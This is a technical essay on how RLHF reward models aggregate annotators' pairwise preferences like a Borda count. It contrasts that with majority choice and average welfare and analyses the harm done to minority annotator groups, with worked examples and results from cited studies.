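The main argument for the Borda count is that it favors responses with broad support. In the running example, everyone ranks b first or second, while 40% of people rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. That is a fair description of b, but a response that a small group hates can still win if it has the highest average win rate. The Borda count also takes into account the size of each majority, which is useful because a 90% win is better evidence of a widely shared preference than a 51% win.

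Critics reply that selecting for broad acceptability favours bland responses over distinctive ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is partly why some models feel like "the safe average", in addition to any deliberate safety training. This seems plausible but is a prediction from the voting rule. Testing it would require training two models on the same multi-label data, one with individual labels and one with majority votes, and comparing their responses.

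The case for majority choice is that its winner is stable. If a model produces b, 60% of people would prefer a, and no other response could win a majority against a. The winner also doesn't depend on how often the developer sampled other responses. This independence matters more for language models than for elections, because language models have no nominated candidates. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the Copeland rule can lose only a limited amount of average welfare, however many candidates there are. It also derives an upper bound for the Borda count, so this doesn't favour either rule.

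However, majority choice gives no winner when majority preferences form a cycle, and it can select a response that 49% of people hate. Training on majority labels makes the second problem worse because the labels don't record how close the vote was, so the model may produce that response almost exclusively. A developer who prefers the majority's choice but wants to keep some variety would do better to limit the score gaps directly or use a rule that outputs a mixture of responses.

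For a prompt with a full table of win rates, an auditor can compute the Borda winner and the majority winner in a few minutes. I would start with the prompts where the two differ, and read the responses before deciding which rule to trust.

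## Comparing the result with average welfare

Average welfare, like majority choice, ranks response a first. A response's average welfare is the mean value that people in the population place on it. In the running example, 60% of people value a at 10 and everyone else values it at 0, so its average welfare is 6, compared with 2.8 for b and 2 for c. The reward model ranks b first, although a is worth more than twice as much to people on average.

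The reason is that annotators report which response they prefer but not by how much. Suppose the 60% group valued a at 4 instead of 10. They would still prefer a to b and c, so every label would stay the same and the reward model would still rank b first. But a's average welfare would be 2.4, which is less than b's 2.8, so b would deserve to rank first. The order of a and b by average welfare changes when the group values a at about 4.7, and a developer can't tell from the comparisons whether the group's value is above or below that.

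### Percentiles in place of values

An identity from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows what the Borda count does to people's values. Define a response's percentile for one person as the share of responses drawn from μ that the person values less, counting ties as half. (The response ties with itself.) Then

Borda(y) = average over people of y's percentile,

average welfare W(y) = average over people of y's value.

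The proof changes the order of summation, as in the lunch example, where adding up votes by ballot or by opponent gave the same total. The share of opponents that one person ranks below y is y's percentile in that person's ranking.

With three equally sampled responses, a person's favourite has a percentile of 0.83, the middle one 0.5 and the least favourite 0.17. In the running example, 60% of people put a at 0.83 and 40% put it at 0.17, for an average of 0.57. For b, 30% put it at 0.83 and 70% at 0.5, for an average of 0.60. The 60% group's strong preference for a adds no more to a's Borda count than a slight preference would.

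When a person's values for the sampled responses follow a bell curve, a response's percentile changes more slowly with its value toward both ends. A response one standard deviation above the person's average is at the 84th percentile, 34 points above an average one. Going from two standard deviations to three adds only about 2 points. So the Borda count gives extreme values less weight than average welfare does.

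### When the two orders agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by average welfare under one condition on how people differ. Let ε(y) be the amount by which a person's value for y departs from the population's average value for y. The condition is that these deviations are independent from one response to the next and have the same distribution for every response. (They also need enough spread near zero for a small difference in averages to change some votes.)

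Suppose y has a higher average than z. Values are spread the same way around both averages, so the distribution for y is the distribution for z moved upwards. Then y beats z more than half the time, and its win rate against any third response is at least as high as z's. An earlier section showed that no sampling distribution μ can then put z above y, so the agreement holds for any μ.

Some departures from this condition are harmless. If one annotator values every response two points higher than others do, the two points cancel in every comparison. Unequal spread is more serious. In the running example, the standard deviation of people's values is 4.9 for a, 0.6 for b and zero for c. Independence is also doubtful, because someone who likes one long response unusually well probably likes other long responses too.

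Unequal spread can reverse the order even when the deviations are independent and follow bell curves. Suppose y has an average value of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, z has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and x has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. y beats z 53% of the time and x 63% of the time, while z beats x 87% of the time. With equal sampling, z has a Borda count of 0.61 and y has only 0.55, because people disagree so much about y that it often loses even to x.

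*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains why majority choice gets this example right. If deviations from the average are symmetric, the response with the higher average welfare wins every head-to-head majority vote. When two responses have equal averages, symmetry splits the vote evenly, and raising one response's average can only gain it votes. The symmetry has to hold for a person's whole set of deviations. For each person who likes y more than average and z less, there must be an equally likely person with the opposite pattern. The paper states the condition for one response at a time, which isn't enough for the proof.

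Aouad and colleagues therefore propose choosing the scores that put as many labelled pairs as possible in the right order, instead of minimising the logistic loss. They tested this on simulated people modelled on real users, without requiring symmetry. The standard fit disagreed with the population's true average preference on 12% of comparisons, and theirs disagreed on 8%. The running example isn't symmetric, but majority choice still happens to pick the response with the highest average welfare.

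### What annotators' noise reveals

So far, everyone in the running example has always picked the response they value more. If people sometimes make mistakes, and make more of them when two responses are close in value, then how often they make mistakes is evidence of how strongly they prefer one response to the other.

Gölz and colleagues model this by assuming that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers y to z with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))). A larger η means less noise. (They write β for this parameter, but η, which Halpern and colleagues use, avoids confusion with the β of the KL penalty.)

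Near zero, σ(t) is close to the straight line ½ + t/4. When η times every gap in value is small, we can replace each person's choice probability with this line and average over people and opponents:

Borda(y) ≈ ½ + (η/4) · (W(y) − average of W(z) over z drawn from μ).

Under the linear approximation to σ, the subtracted average is the same for every response, so the Borda count is a shifted and rescaled version of average welfare and ranks responses in the same order. The approximation is good up to a gap of about 1, where σ is 0.73 and the line gives 0.75. At a gap of 2, σ is 0.88 and the line gives 1. At large gaps σ is almost flat, so the probability depends almost entirely on which response has higher welfare.

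The table shows this model applied to the running example with every value divided by 10, so average welfare is 0.6 for a, 0.28 for b and 0.2 for c. Sampling is uniform.

| η | Borda(a) | Borda(b) | Borda(c) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.46 | a |
| 4.6 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.40 | a |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.39 | a |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.36 | a |
| 30 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.35 | b |
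| No noise | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 | b |

At η = 1, the straight-line formula gives the same Borda counts to two decimals. At η = 10, it would put a's Borda count at 1.1, which is impossible. The order is still right there, and b overtakes a only when η reaches about 23. Most people value b only slightly more than c, so noisy annotators often choose c. This removes most of the lopsided win over c that would otherwise put b ahead of a.

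A developer who trains annotators to be more consistent could therefore move the reward model further from average welfare. Something similar happens in Shirali and colleagues' earlier example with two types of people, where y₂ has the highest average value, 5 against 4.5 for y₁. With uniform sampling, y₁ comes first, but doubling the noise puts y₂ first.

Aouad and colleagues measure how strongly the fit compresses people's preferences. They assume that each person's values are a weighted sum of the responses' features and that the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed. A reward model of the same form then learns a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their answers. This variance is 0.25 for an answer that is equally likely to go either way and about 0.05 for one that is 95% predictable, so people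 who are sure of their answers get less weight.

Strong preferences count for more than mild ones, but only up to a fixed limit. A person's weight in the fit falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of their preferences, so the product of weight and strength levels off instead of vanishing. If each feature difference has a standard deviation of 1, someone with preferences ten times as strong as those of a person whose preference weights have total length 1 moves the fit about 1.9 times as much. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that, in the limit, the fit ignores the people who care most.

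The paper's two-response example also fits this reading. Suppose 70% of people value y at 1 more than z, 30% value it at M less than z, and everyone chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. If M is 10, y is worse than z by 2.3 on average. But y wins 51% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first, and would do so however large M became. The 30% do affect the result, because y would win 73% of the time without them, but once they are nearly certain to choose z, increasing M adds almost nothing to their effect.

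### Two populations with the same data

A different training method could not fully solve the problem, because the comparisons lack the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses, a and b (not those of the running example), and two groups of equal size. Everyone values a at 0.

| Population | Half value b at | The other half value b at | Average welfare of b |
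|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | −3 | −1 |

In both populations, half the people prefer a and half prefer b, so the comparisons look identical even with unlimited labels. But b gives higher average welfare than a in population one and lower in population two. Given the same data, a deterministic method must rank the responses the same way for both populations, so its ranking is wrong for at least one.

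Noise in people's choices doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that for 20% of people y is worth 5 more than z, and for the other 80% it is worth about 0.5 less. With Bradley–Terry noise, y wins 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.377, or 50%, of comparisons, and its average value is 0.6 higher than z's. If we swap y and z in everyone's preferences, y still wins 50%, but its average value is now 0.6 lower. Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking by average value cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons under any continuous model of how people choose. Halpern and colleagues attribute this to the curve that turns a gap in value into a probability. If that curve were a straight line, averaging the probabilities would be the same as averaging the gaps. With any other curve, two populations can have the same win rates but different average values.

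The result applies when comparisons are pooled without annotators' identities. Knowing which labels came from the same person can help, and a later section covers how developers can use this information.

Still, if a share p of people prefer y to z and choose without noise, z has the higher average welfare only if those who prefer z care more than p/(1 − p) times as much, on average, as those who prefer y. In the running example, 60% prefer a to b, so b would have the higher average only if the other 40% cared more than 1.5 times as much. The 60% value a at 7 more than b, and the 40% value b at 2.5 more than a on average, so a has the higher average. For b against c, where 90% prefer b, the threshold is 9. An auditor can't observe how much more one group cares than the other but can often judge whether a given ratio is plausible. A group might care nine times as much as others about medical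 advice for its own condition, but it would be surprising if it cared nine times as much about the tone of a reply.

### How much welfare the Borda winner can lose

Even if a developer can't find the response with the highest average welfare, the reward model may pick one that isn't much worse. Distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare of the response a rule picks.

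Without assumptions about people's values, the ratio of the best response's average welfare to the winner's can be arbitrarily large. In the running example, it is 6/2.8, or about 2.1. If everyone valued b and c at a hundredth as much, the noiseless comparisons would not change, but the ratio would be 214. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that no deterministic rule has bounded distortion in this setting, and that with many voters the best randomised rule picks a winner uniformly at random.

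Gölz and colleagues get finite bounds by assuming noisy choices and values between 0 and 1, as in the previous table. Their bounds depend on the quantity

K = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 unless η is small. They assume unlimited comparisons, with the two responses drawn independently from μ. The Borda count's distortion is at most K², which is about η²/4, and grows at least as fast as η. When each annotator provides one comparison, no rule can guarantee better than K if there are many responses.

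As an example, they suppose that a person would choose the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, which gives η ≈ 4.6. The best any rule can guarantee is then a factor of 2.3, and their formulas put the Borda count's worst case between 3.1 and 5.5. If people made that mistake 0.1% of the time, η would be 6.9, the best guarantee would be 3.5 and the upper bound for the Borda count would be 12. These numbers are less alarming than the impossibility result might suggest, although even a factor of 3 would be a poor outcome, since it means losing two thirds of the achievable welfare.

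The proof of the upper bound approximates σ by straight lines in two steps. The curve's steepest slope is 1/4, at zero. Let ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η, which is the slope of the line from the middle of the curve to its value at the largest possible gap. At η = 4.6, ℓ is 0.107. Because values are never negative, the true win rate lies between two straight-line expressions in average welfare:

η · (ℓ·W(y) − W(z)/4) ≤ P(y≻z) − ½ ≤ η · (W(y)/4 − ℓ·W(z)).

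Let v be the response with the highest Borda count, w the one with the highest average welfare, and M the average welfare of a response drawn from μ.

The first step compares v with the sampled responses. The average Borda count is ½, so v's is at least ½. Averaging the upper bound over opponents then gives W(v)/4 ≥ ℓ·M. Since K = 1/(4ℓ), M is at most K·W(v).

The second step uses the fact that v's Borda count is at least as high as w's. Applying the upper bound to v and the lower bound to w gives

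ℓ·W(w) ≤ W(v)/4 + (¼ − ℓ)·M.

Replacing M with K·W(v) and simplifying gives the bound W(w) ≤ K²·W(v). The factor K appears twice because the Borda count compares v and w only through the other sampled responses. The maximal lotteries rule outputs a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average. The proof of its bound uses the approximation only once and gives the optimal factor, K.

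The proof that no rule can beat K uses one unusual response among many ordinary ones. At η = 4.6, suppose 19% of people value the unusual response at 1 and the others at 0, while 81% value the others at 0.1 and the unusual one at 0. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly. The unusual response has an average welfare of 0.19, against 0.08 for each of the others, but the comparisons don't reveal which response it is. With enough responses, a rule will almost certainly fail to pick it.

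### Staying close to the starting model

The bounds above assume that training can move the language model all the way to the highest-scoring response. In practice, the KL penalty keeps it near the starting model, and the loss can then be exponential in η. Gölz and colleagues show this with three responses, labelled here as strong, modest and niche. The table uses η = 10.

| Response | Value to 99.95% of people | Value to the other 0.05% | Average welfare | Win rate over the strong response |
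|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 | 0 | 0.9995 | – |
| Modest | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.035% |
| Niche | 0 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.050% |

Suppose almost every sampled response is the strong one. The modest and niche responses are then compared almost only with the strong one, and both nearly always lose. The niche response loses slightly less often because its few supporters reliably vote for it, so it gets a higher score than the modest one. In a direct vote, the modest response would beat the niche one 73% to 27%, but such comparisons are too rare to change the ranking.

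The strong response has the highest score, so scoring the niche response above the modest one would be harmless if the language model could learn to produce the strong one. But suppose the starting model produces the modest and niche responses about equally often and the strong one almost never. A limit on KL divergence can let the model shift entirely to either common response while keeping it from producing the strong one at any useful rate. The trained model then produces the niche response nearly all the time. The best model within the same limit would produce the modest response and achieve about 220 times the average welfare.

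The example is extreme because the modest and niche responses must together make up well under 0.1% of the sample. At η = 4.6, the same construction loses only a factor of about 2.2. A milder version could arise when a developer collects comparisons between a strong model's responses and uses them to train a much weaker model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when μ matches the starting model, which is more common.

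### When a middling response wins

Shirali and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which three equally large types of people value summaries of different lengths.

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

With uniform sampling and Bradley–Terry noise, the medium summary has the highest Borda count, even though it has the lowest average value. Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion. However, the medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other two. With β = 1 and a starting model that produces all three equally often, DPO would still produce each about a third of the time. The best policy for average welfare would produce short and long summaries 37% of the time each and medium ones 26% of the time.

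The effect is much larger if people choose without noise. The medium summary then beats each of the others by two to one, and DPO would produce it half the time.

Shirali and colleagues also tested a version of this on Llama-3-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They relabelled the HH-RLHF dataset using three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and mid-length text. In the standard setup, a randomly chosen type labelled each pair. They then measured how often the trained model ranked test pairs in the same order as the average reward of the three types.

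| Training | Reward model | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, one random type per pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Consensus loss, all three types agree | 93.9% | 71.7% |

The consensus loss uses only labels on which all types agree. For each pair, the researchers sampled a choice from every type and repeated this until the three choices matched. This recovers the average because the odds that all types pick y rather than all pick z are the product of each type's odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each type's odds are e raised to its gap in value between y and z, so the product is e raised to the sum of the gaps. That sum is the number of types times the average gap, so the loss multiplies the score gap by the number of types.

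In the summary example, all three types pick the long summary over the medium one in 6.9% of rounds and the medium one in 2.5%. The long summary therefore wins 73% of the unanimous rounds, whereas pooled labels slightly favour the medium one. But the types disagree in more than 90% of rounds, so each usable label takes about 32 individual choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of losses that train the language model directly. With more than three types, any such loss that recovers the best policy has to ignore the pairs on which people disagree.

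The improvement in the experiment was modest, at 4.3 percentage points. Some of it may come from better labels, because each consensus label used at least three simulated choices and each standard label used one. The standard reward model agreed with the average on about nine pairs in ten. Even with the consensus loss, DPO did much worse than the reward model, so most of its errors probably did not come from the voting rule. The simulated users cared only about length and followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so real disagreements may be harder to average.

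### Is average welfare the right standard?

The usual argument for average welfare goes back to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Aouad and colleagues cite. Roughly, if individuals and society both make consistent choices under uncertainty, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual values. Giving everyone the same weight produces the average.

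Shirali and colleagues also argue that a rule for combining people's values should not change its ranking when a constant is added to all of one person's values, because that person's comparisons stay the same. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement.

An example from Halpern and colleagues shows why comparisons can't determine Nash welfare, which multiplies people's values together. One response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare is higher for the first response, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. If we add 2 to both values for everyone in the second half, the products become 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 3 = 9, so Nash welfare is now higher for the second response, even though every annotator would make the same choices as before. This is a good reason not to compute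 Nash welfare from comparisons, but a weak reason to stop caring about equality, because a developer who knew the zero point of each person's scale could use Nash welfare.

The harder problem for average welfare is that people's scales may not be comparable. Neither Harsanyi's theorem nor comparison data determines the weights. In the running example, multiplying the values of the 40% who dislike a by a little over 4.2 would give b the highest average without changing anyone's ranking. The noise in people's choices doesn't provide a common unit either, even though a gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry model always means a 73% chance of choosing the better response. Someone who cares twice as much as another annotator but chooses twice as erratically is equally likely to give each label, so the model can't distinguish careful annotators from those with strong feelings.

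Asking for numerical ratings would avoid the impossibility result but wouldn't solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a least-squares fit to people's actual values converges to the average, so it would give 6, 2.8 and 2 in the running example. But the fit would treat one person's 10 as equal to another's, and someone who uses the whole scale would have more influence than someone who rates everything between 4 and 6.

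The Borda count has an advantage over average welfare in that it gives everyone equal influence. Percentiles put everyone on the same scale, and each person's percentiles average ½ over the sampled responses, so nobody gains influence by feeling strongly or using bigger numbers. But the Borda count also discards real differences in strength of feeling. Equal influence seems fair on a question of style, but much less so when a wrong answer could seriously harm some users.

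A few people's extreme preferences can also dominate average welfare. If 1% of people valued a response at 1,000 and everyone else valued it at 0, its average welfare would be 10, and it would beat a. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also point out that ignoring strong preferences can hurt people with urgent needs, so neither rule is always safe.

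Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some labels don't reflect a preference at all, so it may also be unclear whether there is a value to average. Shirali and colleagues accept that a reward function may not exist in some cases, and that the goal would then have to be defined by how often people choose each response.

Their own survey example shows how easy it is to mistake one for the other. On the question about electric vehicles, "not at all likely" has the highest average reward, while "not too likely" has the highest Borda count. The researchers inferred each group's rewards from how many of its members picked each answer. An answer that few Democrats chose therefore gets a low reward from Democrats, even if the people who rejected it barely minded it. The "average reward" measures how common each opinion is within the groups, and the survey had no question about how strongly anyone held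 it.

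## Finding out what happens to minority preferences

A minority's influence on a reward model's ranking depends on how many responses annotators compare. If there are only two, the smaller group's preferred response usually ranks second, however strongly the group prefers it. But a group that supplies well under half the comparisons can sometimes keep the majority's favourite out of first place when there are three or more responses.

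### Losing a two-way choice

The college-advice chatbot described by Siththaranjan and colleagues is a case of the first sort. A company asks its customers, who are high school students, which answers they find helpful, and some answers mention the Pell Grant. Suppose 80% come from high-income families and would rather read something else, while the other 20% need the information to work out how to afford college. The answer that leaves out the grant wins 80% of comparisons, so its score is higher by log(80/20), or 1.39. Training on that score makes the chatbot slightly better for most students and much worse for those with low incomes.

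By the formula in the previous section, leaving out the grant gives higher average welfare only if low-income students care less than four times as much about the difference as the others. That seems unlikely, since low-income students could lose college funding, while the others would only have to skip a paragraph. But the comparisons don't measure how much anyone cares.

Adding a third response to the sample probably wouldn't help these students. If it were irrelevant, everyone, including low-income students, would prefer even the useful answer without the grant to it. Both useful answers would then beat it every time, so the direct vote between them would decide which scores higher.

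Shirali and colleagues give a harsher example in an appendix, under the heading "Tyranny of Majority". Ninety percent of people slightly prefer one of two responses, and the other 10% find that response offensive. Each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Response | Value to the 90% | Value to the 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
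| Offensive | 1 | −10 | −0.1 | 0.53 |

The 90% choose the offensive response 62% of the time, because they value it just 0.5 more than the other response. The 10% almost never choose it. It therefore wins 56% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.62) and gets the higher score, although its average value is lower.

Noise helps the minority here, since the offensive response would otherwise win 90% of comparisons. With noise, the plain response would come first if the offended group made up just under 20% of the population. But the help is limited, because the offensive response would still win 56% of comparisons even if the offended 10% valued it at −1,000.

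Unlike the students, the offended group could benefit from other responses in the sample. If the developer also samples poor responses that everyone values at −3, the plain response beats them 97% of the time. The offensive one beats them only 88% of the time, because the offended 10% prefer even a poor response to an offensive one. Once poor responses make up more than about 41% of the sample, the plain response has the higher Borda count.

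### Blocking the majority's favourite

The running example works in a similar way. To see how large a minority has to be, suppose that a share m of people rank the three responses b, c, a and everyone else ranks them a, b, c. No one makes mistakes. Leaving out each response's comparison with itself, the total win rates are:

- a: (1 − m) + (1 − m) = 2 − 2m
- b: m + 1
- c: m + 0 = m

With uniform sampling, b comes first exactly when 1 + m > 2 − 2m, that is, when m > 1/3. A group of 34% can therefore put its favourite ahead of the response that the other 66% like best. In the running example, 40% of people put a last, but a quarter of them also prefer c to b. This reduces b's wins and raises the threshold to about 37%, so b only narrowly comes first.

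For any other sampling distribution,

Borda(a) − Borda(b) = ½ − m − μ(c)/2,

so b comes first when m is greater than (1 − μ(c))/2.

| Share of c in the sample | Minority needed for b to come first |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 45% |
| 33% | more than 33% |
| 50% | more than 25% |
| 80% | more than 10% |

The response c can also stand for several responses, as long as the majority ranks them all below b and the minority ranks them between b and a. If c stands for eight of ten responses, all sampled equally often, a minority of 11% is enough to put b first, even if the other 89% like a far more than b.

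The minority gets its first choice, b, only if the majority ranks b above c. If the majority instead ranks the responses a, c, b, the two groups have exactly opposite rankings. The Borda totals are then 2 − 2m for a, 2m for b and 1 for c, so a wins whenever m is below one half. Even with a 51 to 49 split, the reward model ranks a first, although nearly half of people like it least. The Borda count therefore doesn't always pick the compromise, which here is c, everyone's second choice.

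### Bland answers and broadly acceptable ones

A response's Borda count is its average percentile in people's rankings. If some people rank a response first and everyone else ranks it last, its Borda count is the share of people who rank it first. In a large sample, the reward model therefore ranks it first only if that share is larger than the average percentile of every alternative.

Halpern and colleagues trace the complaint that the Borda count favours bland responses to the voting theorists Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. The complaint matters to minorities because an answer written for an unusual need is often useless to everyone else. If 20% of people rank it first and the rest rank it last, its Borda count is about 0.20.

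The usual reply is that the same rule protects the people who would have hated the polarizing response. A chatbot that can't tell its users apart has to give some of them an answer meant for others, so it may be better to choose one that most people find acceptable. This argument is good when the disliked answer is insulting or harmful, but weaker when the answer would merely have bored the people who ranked it last, as in the grant example.

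### Whose comparisons count

So far, each group's share of the population has also been its share of the data. In a real training set these can differ, and only the share of the data affects the fit. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the pooled win rate as a weighted sum over groups:

P(y≻z) = sum over u of η(u) · P_u(y≻z),

where P_u is the win rate within group u and η(u) is the probability that a comparison comes from that group. People who use the model but never label anything have a weight of zero.

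With two groups, the pooled win rate differs from group u's by 1 − η(u) times the gap between the groups, where η(u) is group u's share of the comparisons. If a group supplies 20% of the comparisons, the pooled win rate is 80% of the way from that group's win rate to the other group's.

A group's influence on the ranking depends on its share of the labels, which can differ from its share of the annotators. Suppose 20 of 100 annotators rank the responses b, c, a and the other 80 rank them a, b, c. If they all label the same number of comparisons, a comes first. If the 20 each label three times as many as the others, they supply 60 of every 140 labels, or 43%, and b comes first. If instead 40 hold the minority view but label half as much as the rest, they supply 25% of the labels and a comes first. On a team of 40 contractors, the size OpenAI used for InstructGPT, 14 people labelling at the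 same rate as the rest would be enough to pass the one-third threshold.

Recruitment can therefore change which answer wins even if nobody's preferences change. In the grant example, the company asked its own customers, so the weights matched the people it served, but the answer low-income students preferred still lost. If the company had collected half its labels from low-income students, the two answers would have tied.

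Little is known about the annotators behind most reward datasets, according to *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American Language in reward models. The available information is limited to partial documentation for some open datasets, developers' technical reports and general surveys of crowd workers. PRISM is an exception, with more than 27,000 conversations between people and language models and details such as each person's age, education, religion and region. For most reward models trained on other data, an outside auditor can't calculate η, and a developer can do so only if someone recorded who labelled what.

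### Experiments with simulated minorities

When a minority does badly, the cause could be the share of comparisons it supplied, the Borda count or the later training of the language model. An auditor who has each group's labels can separate these causes. Reweighting the comparisons to match the groups' shares of users shows how much is due to sampling. Applying majority choice to the same win rates shows how much is due to the Borda count. Comparing the reward model's scores with the language model's responses shows how much the later training added.

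Published experiments rarely allow all of these checks. In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write film reviews. Eighty percent of the simulated annotators always preferred the more positive review, and 20% always preferred the shorter one. After standard training on the pooled labels, the reviews were very positive but longer than the minority wanted.

The authors attribute this to the use of a single reward model, but the Borda count alone doesn't seem to explain it. With these annotators, a review's Borda count is 0.8 times its percentile for positivity plus 0.2 times its percentile for brevity. The best review would be both very positive and short, and between two equally positive reviews, the longer one would have the lower count. GPT-2 could write such reviews, since it did when the authors trained it with their own method. The reward model may have failed to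 learn the weaker preference, or the later training may have favored the stronger one. The experiment doesn't show which happened.

In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open-weight model, and had GPT-4 simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences. They varied the number of annotators in each group and measured how often a single reward model agreed with each group's choices on test data. The last column is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

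| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

At 10:1, the reward model disagrees with the minority more often than it agrees. The harm comes mainly from the imbalance in who supplied the comparisons, since it disappears when the groups are equal. The experiment doesn't test whether the Borda count made it worse, because it doesn't apply another voting rule to the same labels. The weighted column should worry auditors, because a developer who tested on data with the same mix of people as the training set would see 69% at both 1:1 and 10:1 and have no reason to suspect a problem.

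Tulu2-7B was then trained on these reward models, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the original model from each group's point of view. Across three pairs of groups, raising the ratio of majority to minority data from 1:1 to 10:1 cut the minority's win rate from 52–54% to 45–46%, while the majority's barely changed. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, so a single win rate could easily be off by seven points, but all three fell. The minority apparently ended up slightly worse off than with no training. The reward model's accuracy would already lead us to expect this, so the result is not evidence that training added further harm.

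MaxMin-RLHF, proposed by Chakraborty and colleagues, fits a separate reward model to each group and trains the language model to help whichever group is worst off. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) shows that this can fail a minority because a small group supplies too few labels to fit its reward model well. The error bound for a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of labels the group supplied, so a group with 1% of the labels has a bound about ten times as wide as one based on the whole dataset.

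Their alternative learns a shared set of features from everyone's labels, and learns each group's weights on those features from that group's labels alone. They tested both methods on film reviews, where the majority wanted short reviews and the minority mostly wanted positive ones, and on school maths problems, where the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. Training on the true rewards gave 0.81 for reviews and 0.41 for maths.

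| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helps most when the minority is small, and on the maths problems MaxMin does better once the minority reaches 15%. The maths results look noisy, because MaxMin's score drops from 0.24 to 0.14 when the minority's share rises from 1% to 5%, and more labels shouldn't cause that. The table doesn't include an ordinary pooled reward model, so it provides no evidence about the Borda count. It does show that recording who gave each label is not enough if the developer recruits too few people from a group.

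### Whose opinions trained reward models favour

These experiments used simulated annotators with assigned tastes, whereas *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared reward models with real survey answers. Yang tested seven open reward models that had done well on a standard benchmark, using OpinionQA, a set of 493 Pew survey questions with answers from 60 American demographic groups. For each question, Yang scored every answer option with the reward model and gave each option a share proportional to e^r, where r is its score. A model is more closely aligned with a group when its distribution needs less shifting along the answer scale to match the group's.

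The overall level of alignment depended mostly on the model. On a similar test with the PRISM data, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the order of groups by alignment was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship groups. Alignment was highest with people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

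A rule that penalizes polarizing answers would produce roughly this low rank for people with extreme views, but there are other explanations. Three of the seven models came from the same project, OpenAssistant, so the models probably look more alike than independent ones would. The method may also create part of the pattern. If a model gives all the options similar scores, converting those scores produces an almost even spread of answers, which will look most like the answers of whichever group is most divided. Members of politically extreme groups presumably answer more alike, so such a model would match them less well. Yang had no labels broken down by annotator group, so the study can't separate the effect of the Borda count from the effects of the choice of annotators or of opinions the models picked up before they were trained on comparisons.

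Yang also prompted the reward models to favour a particular group's views, which would supply some of the missing context, but this wasn't enough to overcome the differences.

### How training enlarges a small lead

When training uses a KL penalty, two reward models with the same ranking can produce different language models, because the size of the score gaps also matters. A minority can lose most of its remaining influence through this effect. Yang argues that the same ranking will produce the same language model, which would be true if training always continued until the model gave only the top-ranked response.

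Suppose there are two responses that the starting model produces equally often, and a share p of annotators prefer the first. The reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), so the exact solution produces the first response with odds of (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

| Annotators who prefer the winner | Output at β = 1 | Output at β = 0.5 | Output at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 56% (the offensive response) | 56% | 62% | 92% |
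| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% (no mention of the grant) | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |

At β = 1, the language model's output matches the annotators' split. At β = 0.1, low-income students would see the grant about once in a million answers. The reward model is the same in every column, so the difference comes entirely from the later optimization.

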